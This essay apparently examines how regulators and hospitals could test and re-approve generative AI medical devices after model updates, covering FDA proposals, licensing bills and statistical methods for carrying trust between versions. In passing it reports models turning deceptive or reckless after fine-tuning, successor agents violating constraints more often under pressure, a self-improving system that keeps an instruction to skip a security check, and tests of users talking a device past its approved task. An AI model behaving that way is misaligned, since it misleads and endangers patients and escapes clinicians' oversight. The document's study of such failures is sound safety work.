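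The FDA is looking to clinicians as a model because a device that accepts any question can receive more inputs than anyone could test. Nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient either. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying its approach is "inspired, at a high level," by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, a model the FDA would adapt to device law.

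The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose is high risk, even though both devices only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk rating.

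A company making an insulin adviser of this kind would first benchmark the device by running a large set of standard tests without patients. The FDA lists ten areas to choose from, including clinical knowledge, dose calculations, recognising emergencies, and giving the same answer when a question is reworded or repeated. Other tests would check whether a user can talk the device into going beyond its approved task. Missing a real emergency would count as a failure, and so would sending everyone to the emergency department. For devices that take actions themselves, the company would test whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

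The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care without showing clinicians its output ("shadow deployment").
3. Let it talk to actors who play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective clinical study, in some cases a randomised trial.

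Some devices would not need the last of these. In both stages, the FDA would want the company to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A good report on the foundation model would therefore not be enough to approve the insulin adviser, and two products built on the same model would need separate evidence.

### When another company changes the model

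The FDA identifies three ways a generative AI-enabled medical device might change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The maker might update or retrain it, the model might keep evolving in use, or the foundation model's developer might release a new version. The possible responses range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one option in between.

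A reviewer could benchmark a modified device again on the same capabilities, with its original results as the baseline. This differs from Bressman and colleagues' yearly test on updated benchmarks. Repeating the old questions would show whether the modified device has lost an ability, but not whether it can answer correctly about this year's drugs. Updated questions would test that, but if the questions and the model have both changed since the last test, either could explain a fall from 91% to 88%. A reviewer could avoid the problem by using both sets and reporting the scores separately.

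Retesting helps only if the device's maker knows about the change. The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to updates to another company's model, and suggests contracts and technical controls. Innolitics asked the agency in 2024 whether a device maker could run a standard test every night to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. That would reveal a large change quickly, but a small fault, or one that appears only under certain conditions, could go undetected for months. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of a replacement is more reliable while it is in force.

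The FDA also describes a confidential file in which a foundation model's developer could describe the model's training data and known failures in health care, and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. But filing would be voluntary, and the FDA admits that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A model developer may earn only a small part of its revenue from medical devices, so a device maker may have little power to insist on disclosure. The FDA could create an incentive by allowing quicker review of updates to products whose model supplier has promised to announce changes and has done so.

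### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in exchange for closer monitoring once people are using it. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a gradual decline in performance. The agency also asks whether other AI programs could do some of this monitoring.

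Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study done months before launch covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. The consultancy's clients would save money, but its argument is good for products that change often. The results of a large trial of version 1 become less relevant as versions 2, 3 and 4 replace it, whereas monitoring produces evidence about the version patients are using.

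The drawback is that monitoring discovers harm after it has begun. Suppose the insulin adviser has 10,000 conversations a month and gives seriously wrong advice in 0.5% of them, and an update raises this to 1.5%. Independent clinicians review 200 random conversations a month, recognise every serious error, and call for an investigation if they find three or more. The chance that they do so in a given month is:

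- before the update: 8%
- after the update: 58%

The first month's review therefore has a 42% chance of raising no alarm, and in that month about 100 more conversations than before contain seriously wrong advice. Reviewing more conversations would make an alarm more likely, but it would take more of clinicians' time and would still happen after the advice had been given.

Lenz (2026), a medical device expert at a law firm, doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA will go through with the trade. The agency's existing guidance allows some uncertainty about a device's effectiveness in return for later data, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The FDA also doesn't explain how a maker should set pass marks for a device that gives varying answers and may keep changing.

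The case for delaying testing until after release is weaker for a modified device than for a new one. Repeating existing benchmarks on the new version, or running it in shadow mode beside the old one, takes little time compared with a clinical study. The FDA could therefore ask for less clinical evidence before a product's first release and still require the maker to test every later version before patients use it.

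### What commenters told the agency

The comment period on the paper closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments offering competing advice.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports rigorous testing but opposes broad claims of "competency" because they could suggest that a system has general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants the FDA to test a device on each task it is meant to do, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent help, and to record where the device is unreliable. It also warns that sharp lines on the risk grid would tempt manufacturers to design products that fall just inside the easier category.

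The Chamber represents companies that would pay for testing, but its point about competency is sound. Passing a medical exam should not let a system do whatever a doctor may do. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though, because the FDA would choose tests according to a device's intended use, and Bressman and colleagues would limit each licence to named functions, patients and degrees of independence. Testing by task would also make updates easier to manage. If a hospital tested a new version on both interpreting images and taking histories, and it did worse only on images, the hospital could stop using it for images and keep it for histories.

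Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned with who answers for a failure. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. Bressman and colleagues would instead hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for riskier functions and restricted licences, with developers becoming liable as systems gained independence. The provider groups have the stronger argument on updates, because a clinician may be able to spot a bad answer but can't examine an update that the supplier installed overnight.

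### Authorising a function or licensing a company

The American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation, rejects the idea of AI as a new kind of practitioner. It holds that humans must stay involved in care and that AI can't replace physicians (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In October 2026 the association published a framework for AI agents that would authorise particular clinical functions instead of licensing a system to practise medicine. An agent would need supporting evidence and would have to maintain high-quality performance (Vaidya, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, 2026). The framework's four questions cover matters such as which tasks the agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable.

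Vaidya's summary mentions no fresh review when the model changes. The duty to maintain performance could be read as requiring one, since only testing can show that a new version still meets the standard, but a developer could equally meet that duty with occasional reports. Authorising one function at a time at least limits the damage from a bad update, because the agent has no permission to perform other functions. The association also has an interest here, because its members would compete with an independently licensed AI.

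The Cicero Institute, a policy group that drafts bills for state legislatures, takes nearly the opposite view in its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The bill would create a new type of health care provider and license the company that operates the AI, not the AI itself. A new company would normally hold a provisional licence for at least two years, then receive a full one if its services matched or exceeded human performance.

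A company can keep its licence while replacing the model that sees the patients, much as a clinic keeps its name when a doctor leaves. The bill has no clause that requires the company to tell the state about a new model or to get it approved. Several provisions touch on the question indirectly:

- The company must report every year that its model still meets the safety benchmarks set when it was licensed. The state may suspend the licence for "model drift" or worse safety results.
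- The company must keep a copy of every version it uses, including parameters and instructions, for two years, so that inspectors can reconstruct a decision. The rule exempts parts it can't access, such as another company's language model.
- A service stays within its authorised scope only if it fits the technical specifications, training data and performance that the company submitted to the state.

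The third provision could have the greatest effect. A regulator might argue that a company which swaps in a model with different training data has left its authorised scope until it submits new specifications. The company could reply that its intended use and performance are unchanged, and the bill does not settle the matter. The exemption in the second provision is a serious weakness because in many products the other company's language model produces the medical advice, so inspectors would have the instructions given to the model but not the model itself.

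The state official who runs the system could try to fill the gap by requiring approval for every new model. But any rule that materially restricts what licensed companies may do, or creates a new barrier to entering the market, needs the votes of two thirds of an advisory board. The official must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. The bill has a clear procedure for letting an AI work with less supervision, which requires the company to submit safety data first, but it has none for replacing the model.

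Utah has already let a chatbot made by Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor. Constantin (2026) explains in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state waived its licensing laws for the trial. Under such a waiver, those laws can't require the company to report a new model, so its agreement with the state is especially important. The state could limit permission in that agreement to one named version and end it when the company replaces that version.

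### Exams built for people

The most serious objection to all the clinician-style proposals is that exams built for people may not predict a model's errors. A doctor who answers questions about heart failure correctly has usually spent years on wards, learning many things the exam doesn't test, such as how to notice that a patient is too confused to give a reliable history. A model may answer the same questions correctly without having learned those things. The studies that link exam scores to patients' outcomes all concern doctors, so they can't show that the link holds for software. Even for doctors, the evidence that compulsory recertification improves care is weak.

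The problem is worse at renewal, because knowledge questions failed to detect the misbehaviour of Costa and Vicente's fine-tuned models. The FDA recognises three weaknesses of public benchmarks, which Innolitics lists as contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness. Contamination means the questions were in the model's training data, so it may have memorised the answers. Saturation means most models score near the top, so it is hard to tell a successor from its predecessor. The medical licensing exam has much the same problem, because leading models have scored far above its pass mark since 2023.

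The proposers partly answer this objection. Patel and Blumenthal say that physician certification is not a "literal blueprint", and all three groups follow the exam with supervised work on real cases. Bergman also insists that hospitals test a system on their own patients, because a maker's good results may not hold elsewhere. The FDA's tests of rewording, manipulation and long conversations go well beyond a doctor's exam. These measures make the first approval much more convincing. They would also answer the objection for updates if the supervised work were repeated after a major change, but the published outlines of the three plans describe supervised work only at the start.

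Human performance is also a poor pass mark for a successor. Bergman and colleagues use the median test-taker, and the FDA suggests comparing devices with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Digital Health Insights questions how such a standard would fit with legal liability or satisfy worried patients. The standard could also hide a decline between versions. Suppose a median clinician handles 85% of a set of cases correctly, the predecessor 95% and the successor 87%. The successor would pass, but it would make 130 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with the predecessor's 50. A hospital that already has the predecessor should compare the two versions directly.

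Some critics doubt that the comparison with clinicians adds anything. Lenz points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and worries that new names will cause confusion. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated procedures. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, defended the comparison, telling Craven that these tools behave more like learning systems than fixed devices. That is true of some agents, but many models do not learn between updates. For those models, the useful ideas to borrow from medicine are a limited scope, a supervised start and permission that expires,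 because none of these requires the software to learn as a doctor does.

Supervision also takes clinicians' time, and Rariy warns that they are already stretched and can't realistically check everything an AI system produces. If a supervised start meant reviewing 500 cases at five minutes each, it would take about 42 hours. Repeating it for a new version every month would take 500 hours a year at each site. Hospitals could reduce this time by matching the number of cases to the size of the change and the risk of the task, or by sharing results with other hospitals that use the same version in the same way.

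The FDA is open to letting a language model judge some of the results if the judge is as independent of the maker of the device and the developer of its underlying model as a human expert would have to be. An AI judge could check thousands of conversations, but its developer may update it too. If the device's score then fell, the hospital would not know whether the device had got worse or the judge had got stricter. The hospital would need to use the same version of the judge to compare the old and new versions of the device, and have clinicians check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

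## Whether a successor should inherit its predecessor's trust

Any rule for updated AI systems implies a view, usually unstated, of how much the old version's record should count towards trusting the new one. Suppose clinicians have checked all 10,000 discharge summaries written by a hospital's program and found ten with a serious error, such as a missing allergy. The supplier now delivers a successor. The hospital could let it take over at once, vet it as if it had no predecessor, or count part of the old record in its favour.

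### Three positions

Under full inheritance with monitoring, the successor keeps all its predecessor's permissions until somebody finds a fault. Many people follow this approach, though few argue for it openly. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies replacing the model inside an AI agent typically give the new model the same role description, memories and standing rules, and assume that the agent will behave as before. The Cicero Institute's bill comes close to making this approach law, as it would let a licensed company replace its model and report on safety once a year.

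Some existing rules allow a weaker kind of inheritance, in which the maker must argue that the change did no harm but need not build a new record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples: the FDA's 510(k) process, which tests for substantial equivalence, and a French railway law that requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before.

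If a successor inherits no trust, a record applies only to the exact version that earned it. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of successive releases of open-source chat models, concludes that nobody should assume a trust score holds for a later release without measuring it again. It recommends a new audit after any change to the parameters, the training recipe, the model's size or even the template that formats a conversation. The audit is a case study of only eight transitions between releases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the same argument about models anyone can download, because a few hundred training examples can remove their safety training and nobody is required to test the modified model before using it.

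Standard statistical methods also favour giving a successor none of its predecessor's trust. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that these methods usually assume a constant failure rate, so any change to a self-driving car or to the roads it uses invalidates the earlier data. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every software update can make a car's accident record less predictive.

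Under partial credit, the value of the old record depends on what changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, proposes analysing the impact of every change that could affect safety. A minor change might need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's core behaviour or physical powers might need a new evaluation. Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a tool needs no new approval if its version, requirements and working environment are unchanged. If a change affects how the tool's output supports certification, the tool must qualify again, however small the change looks. The aviation rule is a better test than the EU's one-third rule, which measures only how much computing the modification used.

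Comparisons of old and new versions give little support for letting a successor fully inherit its predecessor's trust. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested predecessors and successors from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate fell in five successors and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 in the GPT family, and both increases were too large to attribute to chance. Nine families are too few to show how often updates do harm in general, but these increases are enough to reject the assumption that a newer version is at least as safe as its predecessor.

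### What stays the same when a doctor returns

A physician who returns to practice after four years is the same person, with the same memories, much the same character and the same legal responsibility for past work. Boards can therefore concentrate on whether the physician's knowledge and skill have faded. An AI successor has only some of this continuity.

An agent's saved memories can pass to a new model, and Kang and colleagues tested how much of the agent's behavior carries over with them. They wrote a persona for a workplace assistant whose principles included that rules are non-negotiable, and added three memories of it resisting pressure to cut corners. They gave the persona and memories to three models from different developers and tested the resulting agents on scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Each agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.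 It then made a decision, often under pressure from a deadline or a manager, and decided again after someone challenged its choice.

In 5,760 runs, all three models promised to follow the rules, but they differed in how they then behaved. Only some swaps of one model for another changed the agent's behaviour significantly. The persona and memories made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two. A hospital that interviewed the successor about its principles, as it might interview a returning doctor, would not have learned how it would behave. The models came from three different families, so the experiment resembles changing supplier more than retraining, and a more closely related successor might behave more like its predecessor.

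A successor can still differ in character from a closely related predecessor. In the fine-tuning experiments, models became deceptive or reckless even though they kept nearly all their parameters or all their measured knowledge. A doctor who spends four years at home with children does not undergo that kind of change.

A model has no legal responsibility to pass on to its successor, because the developer or the hospital answers for its errors. A doctor's disciplinary record follows the doctor to the next job, whereas a supplier can retire a product with a bad record and sell its successor under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this problem in markets where AI agents rely on their reputations. An agent that misbehaves and keeps its identity gets a lower score but retains part of its track record, while one that starts again under a new identity loses both the bad score and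 the track record.

Suppliers have an interest in passing on good records and leaving bad ones behind. A hospital that lets successors inherit permissions should therefore carry over restrictions too, until new evidence justifies lifting them. Faults can also pass from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a system that rewrites its own instructions. Corrupted test tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

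A change to a model can also affect far more patients at once than one doctor's gradual decline, because a supplier can replace every copy of the model overnight. If 200 hospitals each produce 50 summaries a day and an update adds one serious error per 1,000 summaries, the network gets ten more errors a day, while a single hospital sees one about every 20 days and may not notice a pattern. But because the copies are identical, the hospitals can also pool their evidence. Together they could check 10,000 summaries in a day, as many as the first hospital checked in all the time it used the predecessor.

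### Returning doctor, new specialty or new graduate

If a successor is like a returning physician, the hospital should test whatever has probably deteriorated and accept the rest. That works when the hospital restores an earlier version, or when it knows that only a small, separate part of the system has changed. It doesn't work for most retraining, because nobody knows before testing which abilities or habits the training has altered.

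When a hospital gives an AI system a new task, the system is like a physician changing specialty, who has to retrain. A record of 10,000 good summaries is little evidence that the system can choose antibiotics, even if its parameters haven't changed.

A retrained model is most like a new graduate of a medical school that has a good record. The graduate has no record yet, but an employer can judge roughly what to expect from how the school's earlier graduates have done. Choi and colleagues similarly describe a trained model as one sample from its recipe. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers already argue that when a development process has produced many reliable systems, the next one will probably be reliable too. Statisticians can formalise this argument by estimating how good the process is from the earlier systems' failure records, then using that estimate to predict the new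 system's failure rate.

The argument needs many earlier systems, however. Suppose a supplier's process has produced k versions, all satisfactory. If each version had the same independent chance of being bad, the 95% upper bound on that chance is:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The bound is 95% with one good version, 26% with ten and 5% with 59. One good predecessor is therefore very little evidence about the process that made it, whether it handled a hundred cases or a million, because all those cases test the same version. Choi and colleagues ran each recipe 59 times, just enough to support a 5% bound for a recipe that never failed. They also count the same procedure applied to new data as a new recipe, so a supplier that retrains every year on fresh records is like a school that changes its curriculum every year.

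A school's good reputation also doesn't excuse its graduates from the licensing exam or supervised practice. It does give an employer reason to expect they'll pass, and perhaps to plan a shorter period of close supervision.

### The case for passing trust on

Giving a successor no credit for its predecessor's record can keep a safer program away from patients. If the old program makes a serious error in 0.1% of summaries and the new one in 0.05%, a hospital network that writes 10,000 summaries a month will have five extra serious errors for every month it waits, or 30 over a six-month review. Nobody would hear about them, because people notice harm from a bad update much more readily than harm that a good update would have prevented.

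Testing every version from scratch may also be impossible. Self-driving cars must have extremely low accident rates, and their software changes often. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues think that repeating substantial road tests for every version would be unaffordable. If the previous version had driven safely for years, the new version's tests would be tiny by comparison.

The case for inheriting trust is most convincing when a change is designed so that it can only help. Suppose the supplier leaves the summary program untouched and adds a separate checker that compares each summary with the patient's allergy list and holds back any that omits an allergy. The combined system can then release a summary with a missing allergy only where the old program would have done so too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call such a change an unconditional improvement, because the new version should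 be at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was.

The assessor still can't be certain that the checker works as designed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, however long the old version's record of safe operation, confidence that the untested new version meets its safety target can rise only as far as the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm. If the hospital is 95% sure about the checker, even a billion good summaries from the old program can't guarantee more than 95% confidence in the new one.

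If a hospital has only a general belief that new versions are usually no worse than old ones, a long clean record for the old system can eventually count against the new one. In earlier calculations that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe, confidence in the new system first rose and then fell as the old system's clean record grew, because an extraordinary record suggests the old system was exceptional and therefore hard to match. A hospital would have the same worry about replacing its best surgeon with a typical graduate, even if the graduate's school had been improving.

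Littlewood and colleagues show how costly a little doubt can be. If the old system fails with known probability p, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate before any testing could be as high as:

1 − c(1 − p)

With p at 0.1% and c at 99%, the formula gives about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. It is far too pessimistic for everyday use because it assumes that a worse successor fails every time. But nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the 1% doubt about the change, so a better record for the old system would hardly lower it.

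The examples with testing are less extreme. An assessor who was 90% confident in the new version needed 100,000 runs without failure to support a claim of 1.14 failures per 10,000. A standard calculation that ignored the old system needed only about 40,000. At 99% confidence, using the old record reduced the runs needed to support a claim of about 2.6 failures per 100,000 from 175,000 under the standard calculation to 100,000. The two methods define their claims differently, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a cautious assessor gains from an old record only when there is strong evidence about the change itself.

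A hospital can reduce the drawbacks of waiting without fully trusting a successor at the start. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions recent work on staged deployment, which limits a car's early operation and uses further safe driving to support stronger predictions. A successor could similarly start on two wards and expand to the others if it performs safely.

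### Putting a number on partial credit

Medical statisticians have faced a similar problem with clinical trials, since an earlier trial of the same drug is useful evidence but may have involved different patients. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed giving the old data a reduced weight. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the new data arrive. Their version, the power prior, is:

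prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the failure rate, L(θ | old data) is how probable the old results would be at that rate, and π₀ is what the assessor believed about θ before seeing any data. The exponent a ranges from 0, where the old cases don't count, to 1, where they count in full.

Suppose π₀ is uniform, so that every failure rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible. With x₀ failures in n₀ old cases and x₁ failures in n₁ new ones, the successor's failure rate then follows this distribution:

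Beta(1 + a·x₀ + x₁, 1 + a·(n₀ − x₀) + n₁ − x₁)

The first number grows with failures and the second with successes, and each old case counts as a fraction a of a new one. Suppose the hospital tests the successor on 500 new cases and finds no serious errors, and the predecessor had ten failures in 10,000 cases. The hospital wants an upper bound that has a 95% chance of exceeding the successor's failure rate.

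| Credit (a) | Old cases counted | Distribution | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Beta(11, 10,491) | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | Beta(2, 1,500) | 0.32% |
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 501) | 0.60% |

The new results are the same in all three rows, but the bound for no credit is nearly four times the bound for full credit. If the hospital had set a limit of 0.3%, the successor would pass only if a were above about 0.12. With no credit, it would need about 1,000 new cases without an error to pass, twice as many as the hospital ran.

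The weight given to earlier evidence can matter just as much in medicine. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the HIV drug AZT in 183 patients with clotting disorders, using data from an earlier trial of 823 patients. They tried five weights for the earlier trial, and the drug's effect was clearly different from zero only when they used the largest.

Giving a successor full credit for its predecessor's record isn't cautious, even if the hospital is certain that the successor is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues found that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one becomes optimistic once the new one starts passing tests. If the predecessor was rather poor, the successor could be only just good enough to pass the tests. An assessor using the borrowed prior would discount that possibility sooner than a cautious assessor would.

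### Why the data can't choose the weight

It would be convenient to let the 500 new cases decide how much credit the old ones deserve. But serious errors are so rare that 500 cases can't show whether the failure rate has changed. The chance of seeing no errors in 500 cases is:

- 61% if the successor fails as often as its predecessor, in 0.1% of cases
- 37% if it fails twice as often
- 78% if it fails half as often

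A clean result is unsurprising in all three situations. In the formula, the 500 cases fit a = 1 only 1.3 times as well as a = 0.1. They fit both values much better than a = 0, but only because the uniform prior treats a failure rate of 50% as just as plausible as one of 0.1%. The hospital would need about 10,000 new cases to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, and with that many new cases it would hardly need the old record.

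More data don't fully solve the problem either. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) found in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that when statisticians estimate the discounting parameter a along with the model's other parameters, the estimate approaches 0 as data accumulate if the old and new data differ at all. Even if the two match perfectly, the estimate doesn't converge to 1.

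Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single failure rate it is:

a = 1 / (2·n₀·D + 1)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the old and new failure rates are and is zero when they are equal. The table applies the formula to the predecessor's 10,000 cases and its failure rate of 0.1%.

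| Successor's true failure rate | Best a | Old cases worth counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.21 | about 2,100 |
| 0.11% | 0.91 | about 9,100 |
| 0.2% | 0.14 | about 1,400 |
| 1% | 0.007 | about 70 |

A longer record helps only up to a limit. If the successor fails twice as often as its predecessor, the old cases are worth at most 1/(2D) new ones, or about 1,600, even if the predecessor handled a million. If the two versions differ, counting a large old record in full can be much worse than ignoring it.

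The formula requires the successor's true failure rate, but a hospital that knew that rate wouldn't need the formula. Reznik points out that a rough guess is enough, because doubling the best weight makes the predictions only slightly worse. But the formula treats overestimates and underestimates of the failure rate alike, and underestimates are usually worse for a hospital, so it should lean towards a lower weight than the formula gives.

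Any guess about how much of the predecessor's trust should carry over has to be based on knowledge of the change. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), a reliability engineering review, argues that old data are often a poor starting point for a modified system, and that applying Bayes' theorem to them directly makes the result look more certain than it is. It recommends asking experts how much the modification is likely to have changed reliability. This advice is only partly helpful for language models, because the effects of fine-tuning have repeatedly surprised the experts.

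A supplier's history of updates would be a better guide. *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) shows how to obtain a value for the weight *a* from models of how much results vary between studies. A supplier could do the same with versions. If ten earlier updates had each left the rate of serious errors almost unchanged, measured by the same test, the hospital could justify giving the old record a high weight when assessing the eleventh. If the rate had varied widely, the hospital should give the old record little weight.

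The weight given to the predecessor's record should vary with the kind of failure. Fine-tuning a model on the hospital's house style may weaken its refusals of harmful requests without changing how it handles allergies. The old record can't be used to judge refusals anyway, because hardly anyone asks a discharge-summary program for something harmful.

The hospital should also choose the weights itself, before it sees the new results, because the supplier will prefer a = 1. Ibrahim and Chen advise repeating the analysis with several weights, some low and some high. If the successor meets the hospital's limit even at a low weight, the exact weight doesn't matter. If it passes only at a high weight, the hospital is relying mainly on its belief that the update did no harm, and should test more new cases before giving the successor the work.

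## How to test a changed model, with a worked re-vetting

Once a hospital has decided how much credit to give the previous model's record, it knows roughly how many new cases it needs. It still has to choose those cases, mark them fairly and decide which results would stop the update.

### Why a better average can hide new failures

Suppose a hospital runs both versions of a program on the same 1,000 cases.

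| | Successor right | Successor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor right | 920 | 30 |
| Predecessor wrong | 40 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the new program gets 30 cases wrong that the old one got right. These new errors may do more harm than the old ones, because staff have learned where the old program goes wrong and don't expect mistakes elsewhere.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares two versions on the same cases. It uses only the 70 cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of those cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, so we'd expect about 35 each way. The test statistic is:

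(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 1.43

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 23% of the time, so the hospital has no good evidence that the successor is more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from 0.6 percentage points worse to 2.6 points better.

The test also treats every fix and every regression as equally important. If the 40 fixes were clumsy sentences and the 30 regressions were missing allergies, the hospital should reject the update whatever the test result. A clinician therefore needs to read the 30 regressions, which is feasible in an afternoon.

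Some of the 70 differences may be noise. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, reran two unchanged language models with the requests grouped differently for processing, and just under 1% of their multiple-choice answers changed. At that rate, seven to ten of 1,000 cases would change. The hospital can measure this noise by running the predecessor twice before comparing it with anything else.

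### How many clean cases are enough

For rare, serious errors, the hospital needs an upper limit on how often the successor fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives the "rule of three":

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 cases, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,300.

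The rule assumes that the test cases resemble the real work and that whoever marks them notices every failure. If the markers miss half of the failures, 3,000 cases with no recorded failures show only that the rate is below 2 in 1,000. Three thousand variations on the same 20 patients would be much weaker evidence.

It also assumes that the hospital fixes the number of cases beforehand. In practice, staff look at results as they arrive and are tempted to stop when the figures look good. Usama and Qadir simulated a tester who recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five cases. The tester wrongly passed 33% of updates whose true rate was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

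Other tests stay valid no matter when the tester stops, but they need more cases. To show that a failure rate is below 2%, any valid test needs at least 149 cases without a failure. Usama and Qadir describe one test that needs 172 if the tester has declared the 2% limit in advance, and another that works for any limit but needs 451.

### Marking only the disagreements

Paying an expert to decide which answers are right is often the most expensive part of testing. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) offers a method called DISCERN for reducing that cost. When both versions of a model give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. That difference therefore can't exceed the rate at which the versions disagree.

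DISCERN first runs both versions on ordinary work and counts their disagreements, which needs no expert. If it can show that the disagreement rate is below the loss in accuracy the hospital would tolerate, say 1%, the update passes. Otherwise, experts mark a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN uses their verdicts to estimate the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on 7% of cases, the theory suggests that sampling only disagreements takes roughly a fourteenth as many expert verdicts as sampling from all cases.

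Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models, replaying the audits thousands of times. In the main set of 4,290 audits, the interval for the difference in accuracy excluded the true value once. DISCERN caught 651 of 660 regressions of two percentage points or more, and it raised no false alarms in the 2,406 cases where it could have. With a tolerance of 1%, 56% of acceptable updates passed without any expert marking. Acceptable updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 expert verdicts, compared with 2,906 when experts marked randomly chosen cases.

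The experiments also show why a hospital shouldn't judge an update by its description. Storing the parameters with less precision hardly changed the models' accuracy, but another compression method, which an engineer might consider just as routine, lowered it by a median of 14 percentage points.

The guarantee applies to tasks with definite answers, such as sorting results into categories, and not to free text such as a discharge summary. The language models in the experiments were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The estimate becomes biased if staff choose which cases to mark based on how they turned out, for example by sending a case to an expert because a patient complained.

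A model can pass even if its accuracy has fallen, as long as the fall is smaller than the tolerance. Balachandran extends the method to a series of updates in a way that limits the number of false verdicts, but small losses in accuracy can still add up. The hospital should therefore also compare each new version with the one it originally approved, as the FDA expects device makers to do.

### Declaring what an update may change

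DISCERN needs expert marking to pass a useful update that is meant to change many answers. Usama and Qadir's method, published in November 2026, allows for intended changes. Before training, the developer writes a declared change envelope, which states the kinds of input the update may affect, and publishes a digital fingerprint of it so that nobody can quietly rewrite it later. After training, the tester runs the old and new versions on ordinary inputs outside the envelope and counts every changed decision as leakage. If the leakage is reliably below a chosen limit, the update gets a certificate. This requires no expert, because the tester only checks whether the two versions made the same decision.

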